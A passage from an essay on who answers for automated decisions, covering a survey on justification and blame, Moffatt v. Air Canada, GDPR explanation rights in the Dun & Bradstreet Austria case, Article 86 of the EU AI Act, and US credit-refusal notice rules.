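For both programs and people, participants agreed most that the adviser or decision-maker should justify the advice or decision. They expected slightly more justification from human advisers than from AI advisers, by 0.17 points, but human and AI decision-makers didn't differ significantly. They were much less inclined to say that people or programs should be blamed or should pay compensation. Ratings for justification also weren't closely correlated with those for blame. Ordinary people may therefore separate answerability from accountability, much as Shoemaker does, although this doesn't show that they are right to.

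The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. More importantly, they rated only the adviser or decision-maker, so they could not say that the court or the software company should answer instead. The study shows that people want reasons for a machine's decision, but not that they would be satisfied if only the machine gave them.

In their 2022 paper, Lima and colleagues worry that when a machine gives reasons for its decisions, the people responsible for it could receive too little blame. We usually blame people by judging the reasons they acted on, so a system that offers reasons may look like a suitable target for blame. It may also seem more capable and deliberate than a system that gives none. People may then overlook the responsibility of the developers, who chose the data and the design.

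Explanations might also shift blame onto the baker. If the bank tells her that a higher income would have got her the loan, it can seem that she could have changed the outcome, even if she has no realistic way to earn more. A company that wants to avoid responsibility could exploit both effects, since it decides what the explanations contain.

This argument is based on related research rather than an experiment. Researchers could test it by describing the same harmful decision with and without an explanation from the system, and checking whether people blame the developers less when they see the explanation. Lima and colleagues recommend that companies keep records of human decisions from the time they commission a system, and write explanations that don't present the system as an independent agent. They also want binding regulation, because they doubt that developers will take responsibility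 voluntarily.

### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada has already tried to blame its chatbot in a legal dispute. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

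In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was less reliable than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

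A small claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault. The airline chose to let a chatbot speak to its customers, and it could correct the chatbot's mistakes. If the baker's bank used a chatbot to explain why it refused her, the bank would be in much the same position. The tribunal decided who had to pay for a misleading answer, but not whether a customer is entitled to an answer.

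### European rights to an explanation

In the European Union, that entitlement comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets them obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

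If the baker runs her business in her own name, a fully automated refusal could fall under these articles. Buying the score from another company wouldn't necessarily exempt her bank. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender or other business "draws strongly" on it.

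In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much the company must then disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything more was a trade secret.

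An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this wasn't enough, but the company added nothing. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the decision considered the matter closed. When the customer challenged this, another court appointed an expert. He wanted her to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. He also wanted the company to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether it was telling the truth.

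According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure and principles behind an automated decision, but not to disclose the algorithm. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula alone isn't enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

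This is a sensible compromise for the baker. She would learn more from being told that a higher income would have changed the decision than from a page of equations, and a court could examine the details that she can't. But unless she complained, she would have to take the bank's explanation largely on trust, and the customer in Vienna was still seeking an adequate explanation more than five years after a court had ruled in her favour.

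The GDPR offers less protection when a person makes the final decision, as Herbert does. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act was designed to cover such cases too. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants and those that assess people's creditworthiness.

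Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July, has made that less certain. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so one could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, someone in the baker's position would do better to rely on the GDPR where she can.

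### American rules on refusing credit

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must either give its reasons or tell her that she can request them. These rules also cover small businesses, with some differences in procedure.

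A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific and must be the main ones behind the decision. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The law has no exemption for complicated software, so a bank that can't work out why its model refused someone can't lawfully give a vague reply. According to the official commentary on the rules, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

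These rules entitle the baker to an explanation sooner than the Austrian customer got one, and she doesn't have to understand how the software works. But they require much less than a justification. According to the same commentary, a lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short. A bank could therefore comply by telling the baker "length of credit history", without saying how long a history she needed or why it thought it fair to refuse her for that reason.
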